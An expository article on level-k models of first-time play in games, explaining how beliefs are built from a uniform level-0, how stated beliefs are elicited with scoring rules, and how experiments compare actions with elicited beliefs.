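# Level-k belief hierarchies built from a uniform level-0, and what elicited beliefs show about them

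## One-shot games, stated beliefs and the level-k idea

Level-k thinking is a model from game theory and experimental economics of how people choose in a strategic situation they have not met before. It starts from a crude picture of the opponent as a level-0 player, who has no strategy and in most versions picks every available action with equal probability. A level-1 player expects to face a level-0 player and chooses the action with the best expected payoff. A level-2 player expects to face a level-1 player, and so on, rarely beyond level 3. Because each level comes with an exact expectation about the opponent, people may contradict the model by choosing differently from what it predicts, or by choosing as predicted while expecting something else. Choices alone can't reveal the second kind of failure, so experimenters test for it by paying people to state what they expect.

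### A two-by-two game

In a normal-form game, each player picks one action without seeing the other's, and a table gives everyone's payoff. Nyarko and Schotter (2002) used a very small game in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff, and the second is Player 2's.

| | Player 2: Green | Player 2: Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
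| **Player 1: Red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

A belief is a list of probabilities, one for each action the opponent could take. Suppose Player 1 thinks Player 2 is equally likely to choose Green or Red. Player 1's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 from Green and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4 from Red, so Green is the best reply. If Player 1 instead thinks Player 2 will choose Green with probability p, the expected payoffs are 3 + 3p from Green and 5 − 2p from Red. These are equal at p = 0.4, so Player 1 should choose Green if p is higher and Red if it is lower. Player 2 should choose Red if she thinks the probability that Player 1 will choose Green is above 0.4, and Green if she thinks it is below 0.4.

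Both actions are sensible under some belief. If Player 1 had a third action, Blue, that paid only 2 whatever Player 2 did, no belief could justify it, because Red pays more in both columns. Game theorists call such an action dominated.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. No cell of this table qualifies, because in every cell one player would gain by switching. In equilibrium, each player instead randomises, picking Green with a probability of 40 percent, which leaves the other indifferent between the two colours. Equivalently, each player in equilibrium chooses a best reply to their beliefs about the other, and those beliefs are correct.

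### First-time play and the origin of level-k

People who have played similar games many times tend to learn to play the equilibrium. People playing a game for the first time can reach it only by reasoning, as Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) stress in their survey of the field, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*. This reasoning is circular, because Player 1's best choice depends on what Player 2 will do, which depends on what Player 2 expects Player 1 to do. A player has to work out both choices at once, and according to the survey's evidence, people mostly avoid reasoning this way.

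The best-known demonstration is the guessing game in Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). Groups of 15 to 18 people each named a number from 0 to 100, and 20 Deutschmarks went to whoever came closest to a fixed multiple of the group's average. When the multiple is two thirds, the only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, because at any higher average somebody could do better by going lower. In the first round nobody named 0, and the average was 36.73 when the multiple was two thirds and 27.05 when it was one half.

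The guesses also clustered around particular numbers. With a multiple of two thirds, someone who imagines the others picking at random expects an average of 50 and names about 33. Someone who expects everyone else to reason that way names about 22. With a multiple of one half, these numbers are 25 and 12.5. Nearly half of the first-round choices in these sessions fell near one of these two steps, and no more than a tenth went to a third step or beyond. Nagel counted a band of numbers around each step, so the fit is loose, but more choices fell within the bands than chance would explain. Nagel described the steps in terms of first-order beliefs, which are what I expect you to do, and second-order beliefs, which are what I think you expect me to do.

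Stahl and Wilson (1994), in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, had proposed a similar model a year earlier for games with payoff tables. Each of their subjects played a series of different three-by-three games against anonymous partners and saw no results between games, so they had little to learn from. Crawford and colleagues report that the statistical analysis assigned 35 of the 40 subjects to a single type with a probability of at least 0.90. It classified 18 of them as level 2, 8 as level 1, and 9 as playing the equilibrium with errors.

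In the Green and Red game, a level-1 Player 1 picks Green (an expected payoff of 4.5 against 4 for Red) and a level-1 Player 2 picks Red (4 against 3.5 for Green). A level-2 Player 1, who expects Red, picks Red. Each of them replies perfectly to their beliefs, so the error is in the beliefs. Assuming only that both players are rational and know it would not predict any choice in this game, since each colour is a best reply to some belief, which can be defended by another belief, and so on. Level-0 stops this regress by fixing what level-1 believes. It need not describe any actual player. Crawford and colleagues review the estimates and find that the share of actual level-0 players is usually zero or small, and they interpret level-0 as existing only in the minds of level-1 players.

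### Correct beliefs, noisy replies

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), from McKelvey and Palfrey's (1995) *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, keeps the assumption that beliefs are correct but drops the assumption that players always best respond. Players make mistakes, but they are less likely to make mistakes that lose more expected payoff, and each player's beliefs match how the others actually play, errors included. In the usual logit version, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power λ times its expected payoff, where λ measures precision. At λ = 0 choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

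With λ = 1, Player 1 in the game above picks Green about 49 percent of the time and Player 2 about 39 percent. Facing 39 percent Green, Player 1 expects roughly 4.17 from Green and 4.22 from Red, so he leans very slightly to Red. Facing 49 percent Green, Player 2 expects 3.53 from Green and 3.98 from Red, so he leans to Red more clearly. Both players' beliefs about each other are correct. A level-1 Player 1 also starts from a belief close to one half, but he picks Green every time, and his belief is wrong if he meets another level-1 player, who picks Red every time.

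QRE fits many data sets, though part of that success may come from its flexibility. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further assumptions about the errors it can fit any pattern of behaviour in any normal-form game. The logit form does rule out some patterns, but researchers choose it mostly out of habit and because it fits. As an account of how people think when they first play a game, QRE has the same circularity as Nash equilibrium and adds to it, since players must also solve for each other's error rates. Its claim about beliefs can be tested directly. In the experiments of *M Equilibrium* (2018), beliefs generally differed between subjects and did not match what people chose.

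A model can include both wrong beliefs and noisy replies, as Stahl and Wilson's did in 1994. In the version given in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), level-1 and level-2 players both reply with noise, and level-2 players may be mistaken about how noisy level-1 players are.

### What an action leaves open

A Player 1 who picks Green has shown, at most, that he gives Green a probability of 0.4 or more. He could hold the uniform belief of level 1 or be certain of Green. Player 2's choice of Red is even less informative, because level-1 and level-2 players would both choose it. If replies can be noisy, the choice may not reflect the belief at all.

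Richer action sets help distinguish beliefs, but different beliefs can still lead to the same choice. In Nagel's game, a guess of 22 could come from a level-2 player who expects everyone to name 33. It could also come from someone who rules out numbers above 67, because two thirds of an average can never exceed that, then treats every average from 0 to 67 as equally likely and guesses two thirds of the midpoint.

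Stahl and Wilson's (1995) follow-up, *On Players' Models of Other Players*, shows how much the results can depend on which types the analyst allows. They ran a similar experiment and added, among others, a "worldly" type who replies to an estimated mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. By Crawford and colleagues' count, 17 of the 38 subjects who could be classified were worldly and only one was level 2. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type overfits, because it assumes subjects know parameters that only the analyst has estimated. Their suspicion is probably right, given how well the 1994 figures agree with other studies. But the dispute is about what subjects expected, and their choices were the only evidence available to settle it.

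The best case for inferring beliefs from choices is a 2006 experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford, which the same survey describes. Its 88 subjects played 16 two-person guessing games whose limits and targets varied so much that each level implied a distinctive series of guesses. Of these subjects, 43 matched one type's guess almost exactly in at least 7 of the 16 games. Among them, 20 were level 1, 12 were level 2, 3 were level 3, and 8 followed equilibrium. Such a series is hard to produce by accident, and these levels rest on a uniform level-0. But someone can multiply the middle of the other player's range by the target without having any definite view of what the other player will do. We can identify the calculation from the guesses, but the obvious way to find out whether a belief lay behind it is to ask subjects what they expect.

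### Paying for beliefs

Nyarko and Schotter asked players directly for their beliefs, which earlier work on learning had inferred from the opponent's past play. They were studying learning rather than level-k. In their main experiment, 28 students played the Green and Red game 60 times against a fixed partner. Before each choice, they wrote down the probabilities they gave to the partner's two actions, and they earned up to 10 cents for accuracy. Nyarko and Schotter kept that sum small because, if prediction had paid better than the game, partners could have settled on one predictable cell of the payoff table and collected the forecasting money.

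Subjects chose the best reply to the beliefs they had just written down in 1,272 of 1,680 cases, or about 75 percent. Their choices were best replies to beliefs computed from the partner's past actions about 55 percent of the time, and random choice would give 50 percent. Stated beliefs therefore helped predict the choices that followed, which is the main reason to take belief elicitation seriously, although about a quarter of choices went against them.

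The stated beliefs were not especially good predictions, since subjects would have earned slightly more from their forecasts by reporting the partner's past frequencies ($4.43 on average instead of $4.26). The beliefs also may not have driven the actions, because people may settle on an action first and then write down a belief that justifies it. Nyarko and Schotter raise this possibility and can exclude one form of it, in which people choose their actions from past frequencies and then state beliefs to justify them, but not the general possibility. Their subjects also had up to 59 rounds of experience with the same partner. Level-k is a theory of how people play without such experience, so testing it takes many different games with no feedback between them.

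### The quadratic scoring rule

The payment formula is the quadratic scoring rule. For a game with three actions, one version pays 1 minus the sum of squared errors, where each error is the gap between the reported probability of an action and what happened (1 if the opponent chose it, 0 if not). A uniform report, with probability 1/3 on each action, has errors of 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Their squares sum to 2/3, so the score is 1/3 whatever the opponent does.

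| Report | Opponent picks the first action | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.86 | −0.14 | −0.34 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

For someone who believes p and reports q, the expected score is Σp² − Σ(p − q)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest at q = p, so an honest report gives the highest expected score. A person whose belief is 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 expects 0.54 from an honest report, 0.40 from claiming certainty and 0.33 from the uniform report. With a milder belief of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, the expected score from an honest report is 0.38, and switching to the uniform report lowers it by less than 0.05, so the incentive to be honest is rather weak.

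All this assumes that people care only about their average payoff. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, raised the concern that attitudes to risk or misperceived probabilities could distort the reports. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, worked out how risk aversion shifts them. With two outcomes, the report moves towards 50-50. With three or more, the ratio between any two unequal probabilities moves towards 1. For example, suppose a fairly cautious person regards a coin toss for plus or minus one point as no better than a sure loss of 0.43 points. Under the 2012 paper's formula, that person would report a belief of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 as about 0.55, 0.28, 0.17.

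This complicates tests of level-k in particular, because the safe report and the level-1 belief are both one third each. A report near that point may come from someone who thinks the opponent is unpredictable, or from someone with an opinion who prefers a guaranteed score. But in Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller's analysis, a risk-averse person who is completely certain still reports certainty, so caution can hide a level-2 belief only if the person holds it with some doubt. Ordinary risk aversion also never makes an uneven belief exactly uniform, so an exactly uniform report from someone with an opinion requires rounding or a stronger motive, such as a special dislike of losses. How much of the uniform reporting in experiments comes from caution is an empirical question.

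Nyarko and Schotter saw little sign of such hedging. In their version the equal-probability report guaranteed 7.5 of the 10 cents, yet subjects rarely used it, and their reports swung widely from round to round. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller conclude from the same data that if risk aversion was pulling those reports towards the middle, the underlying beliefs were even more extreme. One remedy is to pay subjects in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that a better score raises their chance of winning instead of earning them more money. In theory this removes the effect of risk aversion, but the evidence from real subjects is mixed.

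## Building the hierarchy step by step from a uniform level-0

To compare a stated belief with the level-k model, an experimenter has to know exactly what a player at each level should expect. For any normal-form game, these expectations follow from the payoff table and a rule that builds each level on the one below.

### The recursion

Take two players, Row and Column. Level-0 gives each of a player's n actions a probability of 1/n. Row's level-1 actions are the ones with the highest expected payoff against this, which is just the average of Row's payoffs along that row of the table:

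(1/n) × Σ u(a, b), summed over Column's n actions b, where u(a, b) is Row's payoff from playing a against b.

For k of 2 or more, a level-k belief for Row is any probability distribution over Column's level-(k−1) actions. A level-k action is a best reply to at least one such belief. Swapping the roles gives Column's levels. Schipper and Zhou (2024) state the model this way in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*.

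When every level has a single best reply, a level-1 player's first-order belief is uniform, and players at every higher level are certain the opponent will choose one particular action. A level-1 player has no meaningful second-order belief, because a level-0 opponent has no expectations. A level-2 player thinks the opponent holds a uniform belief about her. From level 3 up, a level-k player thinks the opponent is certain she will choose what a level-(k−2) player in her own role would choose.

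Ties complicate this. Under the definition above, a player may hold any belief over the opponent's tied actions. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that people randomise equally over them. The choice of rule can change the prediction, as in this game from Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*:

| Row plays | Row's payoff against l | against c | against r | Column's payoff from l | from c | from r |
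|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| **M** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| **D** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Against uniform play, Column averages 2 from l and 4 from both c and r, so a level-1 Column could choose either c or r. A level-2 Row who gives c a probability above 2/3 prefers M, which then yields more on average than the sure 4 from D. If Row instead expects Column to choose c and r with probability 1/2 each, M averages only 3 and Row prefers D. Some applications avoid such ties by using games where each level has one best reply, like the game in the next example.

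### Five levels of one game

Game G1 comes from Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann (2013), in *Beliefs and (In)Stability in Normal-Form Games*, an experiment that a later section covers.

| Row plays | Row's payoff against l | against m | against r | Column's payoff from l | from m | from r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 75 | 27 | 55 | 90 | 31 | 43 |
| **M** | 90 | 28 | 31 | 40 | 35 | 51 |
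| **B** | 63 | 65 | 78 | 42 | 86 | 26 |

Against uniform play, Row expects (75 + 27 + 55)/3 = 52.3 from T, 49.7 from M and 68.7 from B, so a level-1 Row plays B. Column expects 57.3 from l, 50.7 from m and 40 from r, so a level-1 Column plays l.

From level 2 on, no averaging is needed, because each player is certain of the opponent's action and only compares payoffs along one line of the table. A level-2 Row expects l, compares 75, 90 and 63, and plays M. A level-2 Column expects B, compares 42, 86 and 26, and plays m. A level-3 Row expects m and plays B (65, against 27 and 28), while a level-3 Column expects M and plays r (51, against 40 and 35). Two more steps give the full table.

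| Level | Row expects | Row thinks Column expects | Row plays | Column expects | Column thinks Row expects | Column plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1/3 each | – | B | 1/3 each | – | l |
| L2 | l | 1/3 each | M | B | 1/3 each | m |
| L3 | m | B | B | M | l | r |
| L4 | r | M | B | B | m | m |
| L5 | m | B | B | B | r | m |

By level 4 the players have reached B and m, which are best replies to each other. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, and all higher levels play it too.

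Row's B fits levels 1, 3, 4 and 5, so an experimenter who sees only that choice learns very little. Asking Row what she expects helps a lot, because level 1 has a uniform belief, level 3 expects m and level 4 expects r. But it doesn't separate level 3 from level 5, since both expect m and both think Column expects B. They first differ in their third-order beliefs: a level-3 Row thinks that Column thinks Row's belief is uniform, while a level-5 Row thinks that Column thinks Row expects m. In Column's role, levels 2, 4 and 5 all expect B and first differ in their second-order beliefs. Paying for first-order beliefs is therefore a good way to tell low levels apart, but a poor way to tell them from high ones. This limitation matters less if few people go beyond level 3, as the estimates from choices suggest.

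### How much depends on the uniform start

Suppose level-0 Column plays l with probability a and splits the rest evenly between m and r. Row then expects 71.5 − 8.5a from B and 29.5 + 60.5a from M. These are equal at a = 42/69, so a level-1 Row switches from B to M once level-0 puts more than about 61 percent on l. Because that is nearly double the uniform weight, Row's level-1 choice of B is fairly safe.

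A small change in the level-0 assumption can change Column's level-1 choice. If level-0 Row plays B with probability q and splits the rest evenly between T and M, a level-1 Column expects 65 − 23q from l and 33 + 53q from m. These are equal at q = 32/76, or about 42 percent, only nine percentage points above the uniform weight. Above that, a level-1 Column plays m, a level-2 Row replies with B, and level-k predicts equilibrium play at every level from 1 up.

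An action's level also depends on the choice of level-0. M is Row's level-2 action under a uniform level-0, but her level-1 action if level-0 leans heavily enough towards l. Schipper and Zhou prove more generally that any action that survives repeated deletion of dominated actions is a level-1 action for some level-0. *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability* (2026) contains the broader observation that if the analyst may choose level-0 freely, level 1 covers every action that is a best reply to some belief. A researcher who picks level-0 after seeing the data can therefore explain almost any choice with one step of reasoning, so level-k has content only when the analyst commits to a level-0 beforehand.

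### Levels and dominated actions

Some of the model's predictions hold for any level-0. In particular, every level-k action survives at least k rounds of deleting dominated actions. As before, an action is dominated if some alternative gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, but the alternative may now be a random mixture of actions. Each round deletes all dominated actions for both players, and more actions may be dominated in the smaller game that remains.

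The proof is by induction and does not require level-0 to be uniform. A level-1 action is a best reply to some belief. If another action or mixture always gave a higher payoff, it would also give a higher average payoff under that belief, so a level-1 action cannot be dominated and survives the first round. Now suppose every level-k action survives k rounds. A level-(k+1) action is a best reply to a belief that puts all its weight on the opponent's level-k actions, which are still available at the start of each of the first k + 1 rounds. Nothing can therefore dominate the level-(k+1) action in any of those rounds, so it survives all k + 1 of them.

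G1 shows how tight the bound can be. Playing M with probability 0.46 and B with probability 0.54 earns Row 75.4, 48.0 and 56.4 against Column's three actions, where T earns 75, 27 and 55. Round one therefore deletes T. With T gone, an even mixture of m and r beats l for Column, so round two deletes l. B then beats M against both of Column's remaining actions, so round three deletes M, and round four deletes r. Level 1 plays l, level 2 plays M and level 3 plays r, in each case at the last level where the result allows it. (Hyndman and colleagues list G1 as a game that deletion does not solve, which is correct if only single actions, and not mixtures, can dominate.)

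Liu and Ziegler point out that if deletion leaves one action per player after some number of rounds, the choice of level-0 makes no difference from that level upwards. In G1, everyone at level 4 or above plays the equilibrium under any level-0. But most people seem to use lower levels, where the choice of level-0 still matters in this game.

The converse of the result is false. In Liu and Ziegler's U, M, D game, deletion removes nothing, because every action is a best reply to some belief. Column's l, however, is a best reply only to an even split between U and M. A level-2 Column could hold that belief only if U and M were both level-1 actions for Row. U is a level-1 action only if level-0 puts at least 2/3 on l, and M only if level-0 puts at least 2/3 on c, so they can't both be level-1 actions. No level-0 therefore makes l a level-2 action, so level-k rules out actions that deletion permits,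 even when the analyst doesn't know what level-0 is. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes level-0 as selecting a path through the successively smaller sets that deletion leaves.

Choices need not converge as the level rises. In the Green and Red game of the previous section, no action is dominated, and the choices of Player 1 and Player 2 cycle: Green and Red at level 1, Red and Red at level 2, Red and Green at level 3, Green and Green at level 4, and Green and Red again at level 5. Schipper and Zhou give a similar example and connect it with a 1928 passage by the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Sherlock Holmes, fleeing to Dover by train, gets off at an intermediate station because he expects Moriarty to overtake him in a faster train. A cleverer Moriarty would go to that station, a still cleverer Holmes would stay on to Dover, and so on. In games like this, a higher level is not closer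 to equilibrium or to any other fixed answer.

The level-k guesses in Nagel's guessing game do converge. If the target is two thirds of the average and each player ignores the effect of her own guess on that average, level k names 50 × (2/3)^k, which gives 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for the first three levels. The reasoning that leads to the equilibrium of 0 instead lowers a ceiling on guesses from 100 to 66.7, then 44.4, then 29.6, and each level's guess is exactly half the corresponding ceiling. Crawford and colleagues report that when the target changes from two thirds to some other fraction p, the spikes in people's guesses move with 50 × p^k for the first three levels. Some of that evidence comes from newspaper contests with more than 7,500 entrants. The spikes are good evidence that people start from 50, but they don't show that people imagine a uniform distribution, because a level-0 player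 who always named 50 would produce the same spikes.

### Expecting a mixture of lower levels

A level-3 player in this model is sure that everyone else is at level 2. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, a level-k player instead believes the others are a mixture of all the levels below her. She is right about the relative shares of those levels, and her only mistake is to assume that nobody is at her own level or above.

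The shares of players at each level follow a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ is the average level. Camerer and colleagues chose it because f(k)/f(k−1) = τ/k, which falls as k rises. This fits the idea that each further step strains working memory more. Their median estimate of τ was 1.61 across 24 guessing-game data sets, and they suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for many other games. With τ = 1.5, about 22 percent of players are level 0, 33 percent are level 1, 25 percent are level 2 and 13 percent are level 3.

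Level 1 is the same as before, because only level 0 lies below it. A level-2 player sees levels 0 and 1 in the ratio 1 to 1.5, so she expects a level-0 opponent with probability 0.4 and a level-1 opponent with probability 0.6. In G1, a level-2 Row's belief in l is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.73,

with 0.13 each on m and r. Her expected payoffs are 65.9 from T, 73.9 from M and 65.3 from B, so she plays M as before. Her belief is quite different from the level-k version, though. If a subject reported 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13, the level-k model would have to treat the report as a noisy version of certainty, and the cognitive hierarchy model would count it as exactly right.

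At level 3 the two models also predict different actions. A level-3 Column in the cognitive hierarchy expects B with probability 0.51, M with 0.40 and T with 0.09. Her best reply is m, with an expected payoff of 60.4, whereas the level-k Column plays r. A level-3 Row plays B, so both roles have now reached the equilibrium, and all higher levels stay there. Camerer and colleagues explain that moving up one level only adds opponents who play their part of the equilibrium, and an action that is a best reply to both the old mixture and the added opponents is also a best reply to the new mixture. In the cognitive hierarchy, no Column at level 1 or above plays r in G1.

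In the guessing game, where the target is two-thirds of the average, a level-2 player who believes that 40% of the others are level-0 and 60% are level-1 expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and names 26.7. If she believed that all the others were level-1, she would name 22.2.

An advantage of the cognitive hierarchy model is that beliefs become more accurate as the level rises. Under level-k they tend to get worse, since a level-6 player is certain she faces level-5 players, who hardly exist. Camerer and colleagues still found that level-k fitted choices about as well as their cognitive hierarchy model. Crawford and colleagues add that the Poisson form is too restrictive for some data sets, and that cognitive hierarchy players may choose actions that k rounds of deletion would remove. A level-2 player gives some probability to every action of the opponent, including dominated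 ones, so she may choose an action because it has a large enough payoff against a dominated one. The two models predict similar choices in most games, so stated beliefs are a more promising way to distinguish them.

### What a mixed population should believe on average

Experimenters often report the average belief of all subjects in a role. Level-k limits the values this average can take, even if the experimenter doesn't know how many subjects are at each level.

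Suppose the Row players in G1 are all level 1, 2 or 3, in shares s1, s2 and s3. Level 1 puts 1/3 on everything, level 2 is certain of l, and level 3 is certain of m. The averages are then

- l: s1/3 + s2
- m: s1/3 + s3
- r: s1/3

With shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, for example, the average belief is 0.47 on l, 0.37 on m and 0.17 on r. In the belief simplex, the triangle whose points are all possible probabilities over three actions, the uniform belief is the centre and certainty of an action is a corner. Whatever the shares, the average belief must lie in the smaller triangle formed by the centre and the corners for the opponent's level-1 and level-2 actions, where the third action is no more likely than either of the others. If Row players on average thought r more likely than l, or more likely than m, no mixture of these three levels could account for it (sampling error aside).

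Ordinary distortions are unlikely to change the test's result. Risk aversion pulls an uneven report towards the centre but keeps the order of the probabilities, so r still ranks last. Careless reports that average out to uniform only move the overall average towards the centre, which is part of the triangle. In G1, the cognitive hierarchy model passes or fails together with level-k, because its beliefs at levels 1 to 3 are mixtures of the same three points.

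However, passing this test is less informative than failing it. The shares follow from the average beliefs: s1 is three times the average on r, s2 is the average on l minus the average on r, and s3 is the average on m minus the average on r. Any average inside the triangle yields a set of shares, whether or not any subject holds any of the three beliefs. If every Row player assigned probabilities of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.17 to l, m and r, the formula would still put about 50 percent of them at level 1. Only individual reports can show whether beliefs cluster at the centre and the corners. The restriction also assumes that nobody is at level 4. A level-4 Row player expects r, which adds the last corner and makes every average belief possible.

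### What a uniform level-0 might mean

The most literal interpretation is that some people choose at random. The cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 implies that about 22 percent of players do. Camerer and colleagues call uniform randomisation a placeholder, but they also use it for a statistical reason. If some players might choose anything, no observed choice has a probability of zero, so one odd choice can't ruin the estimation. Crawford and colleagues observe that the random players in such a model also serve as its error term. The 22 percent is therefore weak evidence that real players choose at random, particularly as estimates from models with a separate error term usually include few or no random players.

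If nobody is level 0, the uniform distribution exists only as a belief. Schipper and Zhou therefore leave level-0 players out of their definitions and begin with the level-1 belief. A player might hold this belief for two reasons. She may think that her opponent will choose without thinking, or she may have no reason to expect one choice over another and so treat them all as equally likely. This second reason applies the principle of insufficient reason, associated with Laplace. Camerer and colleagues connect level 1 with this principle, and Schipper and Zhou mention both interpretations.

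A Row player who is convinced that Column picks at random and one who merely has no idea what Column will do choose the same action and state the same belief if they maximise expected payoff, so paying for beliefs doesn't distinguish them. Letting them watch Column play would, because after seeing Column choose m ten times, the first player should still say one third each, while the second should have changed her mind. Experiments on first-time play withhold feedback, so they don't produce this evidence.

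The ignorance interpretation also has an old problem: "equally likely" depends on how someone counts the possibilities. Suppose the experimenter in G1 gives Row two buttons for B, with identical payoffs. A uniform level-0 over the four buttons puts one half on B, which is above the 42 percent threshold, so a level-1 Column now plays m instead of l. If Column imagines somebody pressing buttons at random, this is right, since that person would press B half the time. If Column is just ignorant of what Row will do, it's hard to see why a duplicate button should change her beliefs. The thoughtless-opponent interpretation therefore handles duplicate buttons better, but it leaves open why a thoughtless person would choose uniformly rather than be drawn to whatever catches the eye. For that reason, some versions of level-0 favour salient options, and these are tested in a later section.

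### Anchored beliefs and full belief hierarchies

Epistemic game theory studies what players believe about each other's beliefs and rationality. It gives each player an infinite hierarchy of beliefs: one about what the opponent will do, one about the opponent's action and belief together, and so on. In principle these beliefs can be anything. Level-k determines them from a single starting point, usually called the anchor. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* argues that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models are awkward for studying limited reasoning in general because they don't treat beliefs and behaviour separately.

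Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2020) separate the two in *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games*. They define a 1-type as a player whose first-order belief equals the anchor, a 2-type as a player who is certain the opponent is a 1-type, a 3-type as a player who is certain the opponent is a 2-type, and so on. They allow every belief that fits these definitions, and the anchor then does not produce level-k behaviour. If the players are rational, believe the others are rational, and so on for m steps in all, their possible choices are all the actions that survive m rounds of deletion, whatever the anchor.

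In G1, for example, a 2-type Row is certain that Column has a uniform belief about her. Column's best reply to that belief is l, but if Row thinks Column may not choose the best reply, she can expect r, or anything else, and still be a 2-type. To get the level-2 prediction, we must also assume that Row believes Column is rational. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that, for every k, rational k-types with k − 1 layers of belief in the other player's rationality choose exactly the level-k actions. But this requires assuming a different number of layers for each type, and the same player can count as more than one type. They warn that a researcher who is free to match assumptions to beliefs in this way may end up justifying any theory.

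By their argument, a choice reveals an upper limit on someone's reasoning about rationality only if the next round of deletion would remove it. Row's M in G1 reveals such a limit because it survives two rounds but not three. B survives every round, so it reveals no limit. A guess of 22 in the guessing game doesn't show that someone stopped at two steps, because 22 is still below the third ceiling of 29.6. An experimenter can describe these choices as level 1 or level 2 behaviour, but the labels don't measure how far the person could reason.

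Liu and Ziegler make each player's level part of the game and let the other player be uncertain about it. A level-0 player receives the same payoff whatever happens, so even random choice is rational for her. This lets them distinguish k, the player's level, which determines whom she thinks she is facing, from n, the number of steps she actually reasons through. If n is at least k, she plays the level-k action. If n is smaller, we know only that her action survives n rounds of deletion. A player who can reason without limit may therefore still behave as if she stopped at step k, because she believes her opponent is one level lower and further reasoning would not change her action.

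A Column player who chooses l in G1 may be at level 1, with a uniform belief about Row. Or she may believe that Row is at level 1 but not work out that such a Row plays B, in which case she could choose l, m or r. Her choice of l doesn't distinguish the two cases, but her stated belief might, since in the second case she could give T a high probability, which no level-k player in this game does. Crawford and colleagues suspect that people stop at low levels mainly because they expect others to, rather than because they can't go further, but they consider the evidence inconclusive.

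## Actions and beliefs in fourteen games (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008)

A level-1 player acts on a uniform belief, so she should also report a uniform belief. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) tested whether actions and stated beliefs agree by having the same subjects choose actions and state beliefs in fourteen games. The two were largely inconsistent. On average, subjects failed to best-reply to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, and their stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions.

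### The design

Each of the fourteen games had two players with three actions each. Subjects played each game once and got no feedback, so they could not learn how others played. They chose actions and stated which actions they expected their opponents to choose. The order of these tasks differed between treatments, which made it possible to test whether people choose differently after stating a belief. An earlier report, *Stated Second and First Order Beliefs and Decisions in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2001), describes games with a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises. It also covers second-order beliefs, discussed in a later section.

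An experiment of this kind needs many games because one game with three actions can't separate many models. Eight games from *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* (Alempaki, Colman and colleagues, 2019) show the difficulty. In each, the row player chooses between A, B and C, and the column player between D, E and F.

| Game | Row's equilibrium action | Row's level-1 action | Row's level-2 action | Column's equilibrium action | Column's level-1 action |
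|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | C | F | E |
| 2 | A | B | B | D | F |
| 3 | C | B | C | F | E |
| 4 | A | B | B | D | F |
| 5 | B | C | C | E | D |
| 6 | C | A | B | D | E |
| 7 | B | C | C | E | D |
| 8 | A | C | B | D | E |

Game 2 has more than one equilibrium, and the table gives the one that is best for both players. Row's level-1 action always differs from her equilibrium action, but her level-2 action matches one of the two in all eight games except 6 and 8. A researcher who sees only actions therefore has to look at the whole series of choices.

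Beliefs distinguish the models better than actions do. The last two columns of the table differ in every game, so level 2 and equilibrium always give Row different beliefs, and neither is the uniform belief of level 1. A single belief statement in any of the eight games is therefore enough to tell the three models apart, provided that people report their beliefs without much error.

### Level-1 actions with level-2 beliefs

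Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list the best-response rate in the fourteen games as 52 percent, and as 59 percent when subjects stated their beliefs before acting. A subject choosing at random among the three actions would best-respond a third of the time. Nyarko and Schotter found a higher rate, 75 percent, in their Green and Red game, but random choice there would already give 50 percent.

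We can roughly compare the two results by supposing that some share of choices are always best replies and the rest are random. That share would be 50 percent in Nyarko and Schotter's data and 28 percent in the fourteen games, or 39 percent when subjects stated their beliefs first. This isn't a literal description of what subjects did, but it shows how weak the connection between actions and stated beliefs was. There was still some connection, since 52 percent of fourteen games is about 7.3 best replies, and chance would give 4.7.

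In the 2004 version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, subjects appeared to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when they stated beliefs than when they played. In level-k terms, many people acted like level 1, as if the opponent were choosing at random, but stated beliefs more like those of level 2, which expect the opponent to pick a sensible action given his own payoffs.

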